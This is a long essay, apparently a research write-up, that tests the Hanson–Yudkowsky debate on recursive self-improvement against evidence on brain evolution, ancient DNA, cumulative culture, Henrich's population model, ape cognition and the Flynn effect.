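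In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky supposed that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage. Hanson questioned this figure in a comment, asking whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky agreed that computers help enormously with some tasks, such as difficult integrals. But he was interested only in gains that people could reinvest in better tools for making tools, and he doubted that computer science would be much less advanced if nobody had invented the mouse.

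That may be true of the mouse, but Hanson had asked about computer tools in general. Those tools include the software engineers use to design chips, and nobody could lay out a modern processor by hand. The 20%, 2% and 10% figures the two of them used were all illustrations, not measurements.

In both explanations of Engelbart's failure, a small team could not replace the work of thousands of people outside it. Yudkowsky thought an AI might, because it could automate more and more of those people's thinking. Hanson saw no reason to think minds would be easier to improve than other complicated things. Engelbart's case doesn't show who was right, because his tools left the thinking to people.

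### What each side gave up

Yudkowsky made the clearest retraction. In "Cascades, Cycles, Insight" he had written that economists do not ask where discoveries come from, and treat better technology as something that engineers and scientists supply from outside the economy. He invited readers to correct him, and Hanson and a reader called Jon pointed him to endogenous growth theory, which tries to explain technical progress from within the economy. Hanson particularly recommended a 1998 paper by Martin Weitzman, in which new ideas come from combinations of old ones. Yudkowsky withdrew the claim and started reading.

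By December he objected that Weitzman's paper sounded to him like an attempt to solve the whole problem of AI in five seconds, since nobody had tested its theory by watching how people get ideas. He also thought that its conclusions relied only on there being more ideas than people to pursue them, and that many other accounts of invention would fit the same data. He allowed that the theory might still be a fine one for economists' purposes.

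Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if Hanson's sequence of growth modes failed to continue. Hanson's main concession was to put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, which is close to saying that the past is a weak guide. He had also listed, among the points on which he thought they agreed, that long-term trends suggest what will happen, but not strongly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about what might happen instead. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky would say more than 10%.

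They also disagreed about whose concepts to trust. Hanson said he relied on ideas about growth and innovation that thousands of researchers had tested over decades, while Yudkowsky relied on ideas he had worked out for himself and few others had adopted. Hanson argued that people who had not yet accepted the new theory could reasonably go on using the old ones. That advice is sensible in most fields but weaker here, because economists had tested their ideas on economies in which human brains did the inventing, and Yudkowsky's main point was that this would change.

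### No common measure of recursion

Hanson's comment on "Recursion, Magic" also questioned the use of the word "recursive." He argued that many important innovations let people deliberately change more things, and that each addition makes it easier to improve everything else, yet the growth rate has hardly ever changed. "Why aren't all these changes 'recursive'?" he asked. He also asked why the word should apply only to changes in the design of a mind.

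He later gave two examples. A larger population contains more inventors, whose inventions can feed a larger population. Cheaper transport lets people trade over a wider area, so more of them can specialize, including in improving transport. Yudkowsky replied that in a recursive process the final product changes an improver near the start of the chain, as when minds, rather than evolution, make minds. Hanson answered that his transport loop had also once been new.

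Hanson also warned against reading too much into the existence of a feedback loop. He imagined a company that asks investors for a million dollars after studying many models of demand for its product. In about half of the models, demand hardly grows. In the rest, it explodes and the company makes billions. The company argues that it is a great investment even if the chance of an explosion is only 0.1%. Hanson wrote that investors are right to be sceptical, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, no matter how many models show that they could. Yudkowsky pointed out that Microsoft and Google had done something like that.

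In early December Hanson tried to settle what "recursive" meant. He argued that if it means that growth accelerates, nobody can call an AI recursive before seeing how it grows, and if it means a loop in which each part helps the next, many recursive processes never accelerate. Yudkowsky accepted neither definition and said he meant the change from y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y), which he had illustrated with bonds. Hanson replied that an equation either has this form or does not, so it made no sense to call Engelbart "insufficiently" recursive.

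Yudkowsky then returned to his Intel example and asked whether much faster computers would speed up the engineers' progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson asked where the line was between the two. He thought Yudkowsky might be able to define that line in a very simple model, but he couldn't see how to extend it to a realistic one.

The Chicago reactor did have such a line, and physicists could count neutrons, but nobody had an equivalent count for improvements to tools, transport or minds. Yudkowsky returned to the problem in his 2013 paper, and in *New report*, the post announcing it, he asked economists to help with the questions he had left open.

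## Did human brains stay the same through the earlier transitions?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed in 2008 that farming and industry had not changed human brains. Neither could check, because geneticists did not publish the first ancient human genome until 2010. Geneticists now have thousands of ancient genomes, and the assumption is false as stated. But the changes they have found do not explain faster growth well.

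### The growth of the brain

The assumption that human brains stayed the same does not apply to the first transition in Hanson's series, the arrival of humans, because brains plainly changed then. *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) reports that the brains of australopiths, upright-walking apes from which our genus probably descends, stayed at about 450 cubic centimetres from 3.5 to 2 million years ago. After that, brains grew quickly. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) puts the increase from australopiths to modern humans at threefold. Brains went from about twice the size expected for body size in australopiths to more than five times in modern humans.

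Researchers disagree about whether this growth accelerated. When DeSilva and colleagues fitted one line to skulls of all species, growth accelerated 2.1 million years ago and slowed somewhat 1.5 million years ago. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues separated growth within each species from differences between species. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates and relationships. They found that brains grew within species, and grew faster in later species. Pooling the species can hide this pattern, so their test is probably better.

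Their result weakens Yudkowsky's argument from hominid evolution, which assumed that the pressure of natural selection was roughly constant. Püschel and colleagues reject a single constant pressure and think that selection for larger brains varied between species and periods. They add that the acceleration is consistent with a feedback loop between brains and culture, technology, language or social life, but we can't tell from skull sizes which of these was involved, if any.

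### How culture could enlarge brains

In gene-culture coevolution, skills that people learn from one another change which genes are useful, and those genes in turn affect what people do and learn. In the textbook example, once people kept cattle, adults who could digest milk had an advantage, and the gene variant that lets them do so spread. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* complicates this example because it reports selection near the same gene thousands of years before the variant appeared.

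Cooking may have done something similar for brains. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and people get more energy from cooked food. *Shrunken Social Brains?* therefore describes cooking as the fuel for the brain's growth. A group that had learned to cook could feed larger brains, which could hold more skills, including some for getting more food.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulates this idea. Its hypothesis is that natural selection favoured brains for their ability to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an individual works it out alone or copies it. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years. An individual's knowledge cannot exceed its brain size. The risk of dying rises with the square of brain size. For an individual with no knowledge, it is 25% at size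 50 and 100% at size 100. Knowledge lowers this risk, can increase the number of offspring, and lets the group support more members.

Young individuals either learn alone or copy a parent. In a second round of learning, they can also copy other adults if they have evolved the tendency. A group that knows more grows larger, and a larger group offers more to copy. This favours individuals who copy well and can store what they copy, so the next generation begins with more knowledge and the cycle repeats.

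In most runs this cycle never takes off, and individuals go on learning mainly by themselves. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a run as a take-off if an average individual, working alone, had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average level of knowledge. They found four conditions that favour it:

- Copying has to be very accurate. If everyone starts as a solitary learner, almost nothing can get lost between teacher and pupil. If everyone starts as a copier, about 85% accuracy is enough.
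- Ancestors have to be good at learning alone, since copiers need something worth copying, but not so good that copying is pointless.
- Knowledge has to improve survival enough to pay for a larger brain.
- The most knowledgeable individuals should have slightly more offspring than the rest, as in a nearly monogamous group. If they have far more, large-brained solitary learners take over and many populations die out.

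A simulation can show only that such a runaway is possible. This one also reproduces some real patterns, such as the tendency of primates with larger brains to live in larger groups, but those patterns also fit the rival idea that brains grew to cope with social life. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, got a runaway in a separate simulation, and it happened more easily when some of the copied skills helped the individual and others helped the group.

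Culture plays a different role in González-Forero and Gómez-Robles's model. Brains reach human size when individuals face a difficult environment and can keep gaining from further learning, as they might with a growing stock of shared knowledge. But natural selection acts directly only on fertility, and brains grow as a by-product, because in those conditions the genes that raise fertility also enlarge the brain. This follows partly from the model's assumptions that survival is constant and that fertility depends only on the number of mature egg follicles. The model also includes culture only indirectly, but culture helps to enlarge the brain in both models.

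If either is right, early humans had a feedback loop that Yudkowsky's five levels leave out. What people made and learned changed human brains, which then changed what people could make and learn. But a loop that improves minds can still be very slow. By Hanson's estimate, the foraging economy took 224,000 years to double. Each round of the loop took many generations, and people weren't cooking in order to make their descendants smarter.

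### Genetic change since farming began

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, along with that of 6,438 modern people. For each genetic variant, they tested whether knowing when someone lived helps predict whether they carried it, after accounting for ancestry. A variant that keeps becoming more common in a way that migration and chance can't explain has probably helped its carriers survive or reproduce.

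The study found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly pushed in one direction, while no earlier study of this kind had found more than 21. The clearest cases include variants that affect immunity and skin colour. But this kind of selection accounts for only about 2% of the change in how common variants were, and most of the rest came from migration, chance and other forms of selection.

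Mental traits depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so geneticists combine the variants in a polygenic score. The score weights each variant by its association with the trait in people today. Over ten thousand years, the score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, the score for years of schooling by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, and the rate of increase then fell towards zero.

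Converting 0.74 standard deviations into 11 IQ points would be a mistake, because the unit is the spread of the score, and the score captures only a small part of the differences in test results between people. A variant associated with good results in modern schools may also have spread for some other reason. Akbari and colleagues note that the variants behind the three rising scores overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of diabetes. Selection may have acted on metabolism and raised these scores as a side effect. The researchers also found no trend in the variants associated with brain volume.

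The trend itself is probably real. The result for schooling held up with weights from studies of East Asians, whose population history could not have produced the same errors. It also held up, less strongly, with weights from comparisons within families. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports that a score for general cognition rose in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, while a separate score for language ability stayed flat. Its data probably overlap with Akbari's.

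There is less evidence from other parts of the world. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested populations in five regions, including Africa and the Americas, and found 31 clear signs of selection, many of them shared between regions.

### Did brains shrink?

Using evidence from skulls, DeSilva and colleagues found a third change in the trend of human brain size about 3,000 years ago, when brains began to shrink some fifty times as fast as they had once grown. They suggested that people in large societies could rely on knowledge held by others or stored outside the head, so individuals had less need for large brains, which use a lot of energy. They compared this with ants, in which brain size also varies with social life.

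Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the skulls were unevenly spread over time. Of the 987 skulls, 578 came from the last hundred years and only 23 from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that mattered most. When they averaged the skulls by century, the bend disappeared, and they concluded that human brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

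DeSilva's group replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this kind of averaging gives one unusual skull from a century with few samples as much weight as hundreds from another. Using a revised set of skulls, they calculated an average of 1,458 cubic centimetres for *Homo sapiens* before 11,700 years ago, compared with roughly 1,300 today. They also listed studies going back to 1934 that had found a decline, including one of about 14,000 skulls.

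The case that human brains shrank somewhat is fairly strong, but there are too few skulls to establish that the shrinkage began 3,000 years ago. People's bodies also became smaller, though by one estimate that DeSilva and colleagues cite, this explains only about 22 cubic centimetres of the loss. A smaller brain also isn't necessarily a worse one. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* places the shrinkage after people had begun to think in symbols, which it describes as the decisive step in human cognition.

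Either way, brain growth cannot explain farming or industry, because brains did not grow. If DeSilva's explanation is correct, human products did reach Yudkowsky's protected level, but they made the brain smaller.

### Clark's thesis

The best-known argument that people themselves changed before industry is in the economic historian Gregory Clark's 2007 book *A Farewell to Alms*. Clark studied English wills and found that around 1600 the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. There were too few high-status positions for all these children, so many moved down the social scale. Clark argued that they kept the habits that had made their families rich, such as patience, hard work and skill with numbers, and that these habits spread through the whole population over centuries. As evidence he pointed to falling interest rates, less violence and more literacy. He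 left open whether parents passed on the habits through upbringing or genes.

Critics such as the economists Samuel Bowles and Deirdre McCloskey replied that children resemble their parents too weakly in such traits for a family's advantage to last long. A patient man's great-grandchildren will be close to average in patience.

That is true of one family but doesn't settle the question for a population. Geneticists estimate the change in a trait per generation by multiplying two numbers: the difference between the parents' average and the population's, counting each parent once per surviving child, and the share of that difference that children inherit genetically. If parents were 0.1 standard deviations more patient than average and children inherited 30% of this difference, the population would gain 0.03 standard deviations per generation. Over the 19 generations between 1250 and 1800,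 this would add up to more than half a standard deviation. Clark's mechanism could therefore work if the real numbers were close to these made-up ones.

The ancient DNA suggests that they were not. Genetic scores for schooling and intelligence tests rose mainly before about 2,000 years ago, long before the centuries Clark studied. This is only moderate evidence against a genetic version of his thesis, because the data cover West Eurasia as a whole, can't follow England century by century, and include no score for patience. If the habits spread through upbringing, Clark's thesis is about culture, and brains could have stayed the same.

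### Comparing the changes with the speed-ups

The intelligence-test score rose by an average of about 0.002 standard deviations per generation, which would add up to 0.04 between 1250 and 1800. Inventions may come from a few exceptional people, and a small shift in the average has a larger effect at the extremes, but this shift is still too small to explain the move from farming to industry, which made growth about 140 times as fast in Hanson's preferred series. Even if a standard deviation of the score were a full standard deviation of ability, a shift of 0.04 would produce only about 14% more people at least three standard deviations above the old average. England's population roughly doubled over the same period, which did far more to increase their number.

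Genetic change is also a poor explanation for farming. People began to farm independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes within several thousand years of one another, although their ancestors had lived apart for much longer. A shared cause outside the brain, such as the milder climate after the last ice age, is much more likely than each population happening to become clever enough to farm at about the same time.

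So the second step of the argument about AI is worded too strongly, though a weaker version is enough for the argument. Human minds did change genetically after farming began, but too little and too slowly to explain either speed-up.

Nobody was steering the changes either. Selection favoured whatever left more descendants, including a variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease. That variant rose from almost zero to about 20% of the gene pool in 4,000 years. Selection could also reverse direction, as it did in Iceland, where it lowered the genetic score for schooling over the last century while the country became one of the richest in the world.

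## Was cumulative culture an earlier upgrade of the human mind?

Since farming began, human genes have changed too little to explain faster growth, but people also inherit knowledge and skills from one another. Cumulative culture is the part of this inheritance that builds up over generations until it exceeds what one person could invent alone. Yudkowsky agreed that it had given people more knowledge and better methods, but he distinguished both from the mind's own algorithms, which he thought had hardly changed. Some psychologists and anthropologists think culture also changed how people think. If they are right, culture was improving the improver long before computers existed.

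### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares cumulative culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that can turn forward but can't slip back. Someone improves a tool, others copy the improvement accurately enough to preserve it, and the next improvement starts from there. A group that invents a lot but copies badly makes little progress, because each generation has to reinvent the same things. *Eureka!*, a review of research on innovation, points out that earlier discoveries also change the problems that later people work on.

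The results of cumulative culture can be far too complicated for one person to work out. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) describes how the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows. The work took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood, and a small mistake could ruin the arrow.

Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* argues that people are surprisingly helpless without knowledge inherited from earlier generations. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They lived on nardoo, a fern that local people ate safely, but probably skipped some of the steps needed to prepare it, and both men died. Their intelligence was not enough to rediscover in a few months what the people around them had learned over many generations.

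People can improve a tool without understanding it. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, students in groups of five took turns adjusting the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, and each could see the previous student's last settings. By the end the wheels were much faster, but the last students understood the physics no better than the first. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* concludes from such experiments that solutions can accumulate through selective copying alone. Better tools are therefore weak evidence that their makers think better.

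In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) compare a society to a brain and its members to neurons. In this collective brain, new ideas come from lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan, who usually get the credit. Darwin and Wallace discovered natural selection independently, but both had read Thomas Malthus on population and travelled among islands. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna says that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart".

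These examples can't establish how much the individual matters. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that nobody has checked a random sample of inventions, and they note that only two people out of millions discovered calculus. They cite a correlation of just 0.20 between intelligence and creativity, but creativity tests are a poor measure of the ability to invent calculus. Many people could have read Malthus and visited islands without thinking of natural selection.

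### Learned ways of thinking

So far, culture could be no more than a large store of knowledge, which Yudkowsky's argument allows for. The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes a stronger claim in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*. She distinguishes what people think about, the mind's "grist", from the mechanisms they think with, its "mills". Heyes argues that people also learn several of the mills from one another, including reading, imitation, the ability to work out what others are thinking, and perhaps language, whereas most researchers assume that culture supplies the grist and genes supply the mills. In her view, genes provide a more modest starter kit: a friendlier temperament than other apes have, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a more powerful version of the general learning that other animals do.

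Reading is her clearest case. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so natural selection has not had time to build a mechanism for it, yet the brains of skilled readers contain a region that responds strongly to written words. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) tested whether learning to read produces this specialization, and whether it still can in adults. They scanned the brains of 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults who looked at writing, faces, houses and tools, or listened to speech. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults without going to school, and 31 had gone to school as children.

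This region, on the underside of the left half of the brain, responded more strongly to writing in people who read better. The pattern held even among people who had never been to school, so schooling alone can't explain it. An area that processes speech sounds also responded more strongly to speech in people who could read. Most of these changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults, although they read more slowly and used a wider network of brain areas. One small drawback was that the region that responded to writing responded somewhat less to faces in people who could read. Dehaene and colleagues think that reading "recycles" parts of the brain that evolved for recognizing other things.

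The study compared different people instead of scanning the same people before and after they learned to read, and it included only ten non-readers. But Dehaene's team also compared the non-readers with 11 readers from similar social backgrounds and found the same difference in the response to writing. This result is hard to explain unless culture had changed how the readers' brains process what they see.

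That does not make readers better thinkers in general. When the participants heard simple sums instead of reading them, the areas used for calculation were equally active in readers and non-readers. Yudkowsky's argument also allows for the brain adapting to reading, because it did so by its usual rules for rewiring itself. Reading probably helps research more by giving readers access to what other people have worked out than by improving the readers' own reasoning.

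The evidence for Heyes's other gadgets is less settled. If imitation were inborn, newborn babies should imitate, and many textbooks reported that they do. But in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported no sign of imitation in 106 babies they had tested repeatedly in their first nine weeks. Heyes thinks that babies learn to imitate partly because adults imitate them. Language is a harder case for her. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the children had no common language. Within a few years they had created one, and younger pupils then made it more elaborate. Children evidently bring a good deal to language themselves, though these children needed a community in which to develop it.

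Culture can also change which solutions occur to someone. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe an experiment in which wild chimpanzees found honey in holes drilled into logs. Chimpanzees from communities that already used sticks for dipping made sticks and got the honey. Those from communities without this habit failed, even when the experimenters left a suitable stick in the hole, which they ignored or threw away. Nothing suggests that their brains were worse, but they lacked the idea of using a stick this way and so apparently did not see it as a tool.

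Moll and Tomasello (2007) argue that something similar happens on a larger scale as children grow up. They think that taking part in cooperative activities leads children to build forms of mental representation that other apes lack. Muthukrishna and Henrich add that inventions give adults new concepts too, since the physics of heat and work is much easier to understand if you have a steam engine to look at. They note that nobody has deliberately run a version of the honey experiment on people.

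### How many people does a skill need?

Henrich's 2004 paper includes a model of when skills improve across generations and when they decline. In each generation, N people try to learn a skill, such as making nets, by copying the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than that person, typically by an amount a, and b measures how much the results vary. A few surpass the person they copied, through luck or by finding a better method by mistake.

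Henrich assumed that the copies follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. On this curve, the best of N people is on average b ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation's average is lower than this best person's skill by a, but the long tail raises it again by 0.577b. So the change in average skill from one generation to the next is

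−a + b(0.577 + ln N).

The skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the critical population:

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577).

The ratio a/b measures how hard the skill is to copy. For a ratio of 7, the critical population is about 616 people, and for a ratio of 8 it is about 1,670. The table shows what happens to skills of different difficulty if the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

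| Difficulty (a/b) | Critical population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 | +2.9b | +1.5b |
| 7 | about 616 | +1.9b | +0.5b |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.9b | −0.5b |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.1b | −1.5b |

The smaller group keeps improving at the easy skills but loses a harder one that the larger group could maintain. Its members are no less intelligent than before, and Henrich assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities.

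The equation can also be used to compare having more learners with having better ones. Because N appears only as a logarithm, ten times as many learners add just 2.3b to the change per generation. If the difficulty is 8, halving the copying loss adds 4b, as much as multiplying the number of learners by 55. People can reduce the loss without genetic change by teaching, writing things down or simplifying the steps. Culture could therefore make people better at learning culture, though how much better depends on numbers that nobody has measured for real skills.

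### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmania's technology was so simple. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago rising seas cut them off. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, the simplest technology of any known people at the time. Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn canoes.

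Some of the difference seems to reflect losses. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Tasmanians also seem to have stopped eating fish. But their stone tools became slightly better, as the model predicts if stone tools were easier to copy.

About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Men and women learned different skills, so after leaving out children and older people, Henrich estimated that 800 to 1,000 people could learn any one skill. In his model, that is enough for a skill of difficulty 7 but not 8. He rejected the cold climate as an explanation because the people of Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, had bows, nets, harpoons and sewn clothing. Tierra del Fuego also had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, and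 they traded ideas with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that the Tasmanian story is wrong. They say bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. The model predicts that the hardest skills disappear first, but making a bone point only required breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against a rough stone. This was easier than making the baskets and bark canoes that Tasmanians still made thousands of years later. The evidence that Tasmanians once fished is also in doubt, because the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals.

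Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. If people copy only their parents, or copy the majority, the link between population size and skill disappears.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the 2004 paper had already covered learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole change is multiplied by p, which slows it but leaves the critical population unchanged unless p is zero. They add that people in small societies usually do learn first from their parents and then from someone more successful, as when Aka foragers in Central Africa learn from great hunters.

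Their formula is a little generous, because it assumes that nothing is lost when people copy their parents. But the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on this assumption. If half of the learners copied the best person, and the rest copied their parents with the usual losses, a skill would need roughly twice as many people to survive. Henrich's side has the stronger argument about the model, but not about Tasmania. In their reply, they left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it.

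### Islands and experiments

The islands of Oceania are a fairer test because there are several of them. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten preindustrial island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations generally had more tools and more complicated ones. But Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and only about five times as many kinds of tool. There were also large exceptions to the pattern. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people, had 43 kinds, and the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000, had 19.

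Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only this one and a study of 45 food-producing societies supported a link with population size. Four others found that tools became more complex only where getting food was riskier. Neither supportive study accounted for specialization, although larger societies have more full-time craftsmen, who get more practice.

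Henrich and colleagues answer that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. The model depends on how many people share information, and a small band that often meets its neighbours may belong to a very large pool. This is a reasonable reply for foragers, who have wide networks. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any small group with good tools might have had enough contact with others. Testing the theory would require measuring that contact separately.

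How much population matters also depends on how complexity is measured. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population matters much less when complexity means how much a tool's parts depend on one another than when it means how hard the tool is to copy.

Experimenters can control who learns from whom. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a study in which Derex's team had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video showing how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then made 15 attempts to draw one. The net earned more points but was harder to make. Between attempts, students could see the scores of others in their group and study one of their designs. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned from the videos and made improvements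 more often.

The title of the Science News article on this experiment, *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, is too strong, since the experiment varied only group size. It showed that group size can matter when people's brains are much the same, but not that better brains wouldn't help. In a separate experiment, Muthukrishna and Henrich started with a group of experts and let others learn from them. Skill fell faster, and to a lower level, when each learner had fewer people to copy.

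The effect does not appear in every task. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, asked people to make paper planes and measured how far they flew. The smaller populations improved the most. Having more people to learn from seems to help when a task is hard to copy and learners can tell whom to copy. Larger populations probably do help to preserve difficult skills, but a fall in population is not a proven explanation of what happened in Tasmania.

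### Toddlers and chimpanzees

Comparing humans with chimpanzees is a natural way to study the value of a better mind. Human brains are about three times as large, and only humans have built cities and telescopes. One explanation is that individual human brains are better at everything. The other is that humans are mainly better at learning from one another, and that the knowledge they built up over generations made these achievements possible.

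Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the two readings in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by comparing 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but had not learned much reading or counting. They should do better at every task if human brains are better in general, but only at social tasks if human brains are specialized for learning from others.

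Everyone took the same tests, which lasted three to five hours in total, spread over several days. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as cups moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze, or working out what a person was trying to do.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
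|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, share correct | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks, share correct | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

On average, the children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks. Chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick, while the children were better at judging causes before they acted. On the social tasks, the children got about twice as many right as the chimpanzees.

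This is good evidence that small children have a special advantage in learning from others, though its size is uncertain. The person giving the gestures was always human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to understand another species, although they had grown up around people. The children were also much younger than most of the chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, and human brains are still developing at two and a half. Human adults would easily beat chimpanzees at the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues attribute that later advantage to culture, but a brain that takes longer to mature would produce it too, and nobody can test this by raising children without culture.

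Chimpanzees may also reason better than people used to think. In a 2025 experiment by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, chimpanzees looking for food in one of two boxes changed their choice when they got stronger evidence for the other box, and they considered how good the earlier evidence had been. This slightly narrows the gap in individual reasoning between chimpanzees and humans, although weighing two clues about food is much simpler than doing science.

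The two readings also overlap. In *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, Lefebvre (2013) reviews evidence that innovation, tool use and social learning all increase with the size of certain brain regions in both birds and primates. He suggests that a single general intelligence may underlie all three. Social learning might then be one of several abilities that improve with better brains. In *Beyond social learning*, Singh and colleagues warn that researchers have focused so much on social learning that they have neglected the other mechanisms behind cultural change.

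### What each reading implies about a cleverer machine

If better individual brains explain most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, a brain three times the size made the difference between fishing for termites and landing on the Moon. A machine somewhat better than a human brain might then open a similar gap, and might do so largely by itself. Yudkowsky used the comparison in much this way in 2008.

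If social learning explains most of it, the comparison shows much less about the value of extra intelligence. A modest change in our ancestors may have let culture begin to accumulate, and tens of thousands of years of accumulation then produced the telescopes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build up technology, so a small change in what it selected for could bring a huge gain. AI developers already try to make their systems useful, so he expected fewer such jumps in AI.

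Unlike Burke and Wills, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it already has much of what culture gave people. It can't gain that inheritance a second time by becoming cleverer, though it might make better use of it. It lacks knowledge that nobody has written down, including much of what experienced people know about running a laboratory.

The social reading still allows very fast progress, but it would come from many systems that share what they find. Henrich's equation gives a rough idea of the possible advantage. With 1,000 human learners and a difficulty of 7, skill rises by about 0.5b per generation, because copying losses cancel nearly all of the gain from imitating the best person. Software can be copied exactly, so the copying loss, a, would be zero. If 1,000 copies of an AI system each tried a different variation and then all adopted the best one,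 they would gain about 7.5b per round, about 15 times as much. A round could also be much shorter than a human generation. But this assumes that the systems can identify the best variation, which in research often takes a slow and expensive experiment.

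## Did schools and scientific institutions already improve the people who do research?

In Henrich's model, every learner has the same mental abilities. But over the last two centuries, governments have tried to raise those abilities through schooling, and scientists have reorganised their work. If these changes made researchers better at research, people had begun to improve the improver long before AI. For this to be a feedback loop, the better researchers must also have made the next generation of researchers better still.

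### A century of rising test scores

The publishers of IQ tests set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and they reset both when they issue a new version. In the 1980s the political philosopher James Flynn noticed that people who took both an old and a new version scored higher on the old one. The old version compared them with an earlier generation, which had evidently done worse on the same questions. Psychologists call this rise in scores between generations the Flynn effect.

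*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples, totaling nearly four million people, from 31 countries. Between 1909 and 2013, IQ scores rose by an average of 2.8 points a decade, or about 30 points in all. The rate was about 7 points a decade in the 1920s and early 1930s, 2 around the Second World War, and 2.3 from the mid-1970s to 2013. Scores on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material, such as continuing a series of numbers, rose about twice as fast as scores on tests of knowledge, such as vocabulary.

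If the 30-point gain, which is two standard deviations, was a real gain in intelligence and everyone shared in it, about one person in six can now reach a level that only one in 740 reached in 1909. Flynn thought this interpretation was absurd. Young Dutch men had gained 20 points between 1952 and 1982, which should have produced about fifty times as many people with scores above 150, but he found no sign of the cultural renaissance they should have brought about. He concluded that the tests measured something only loosely connected with intelligence.

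Later he suggested that schooling and modern work had taught people to sort the world into abstract categories and to reason about things they had never seen. If asked in 1900 what a dog and a rabbit have in common, many people might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals.

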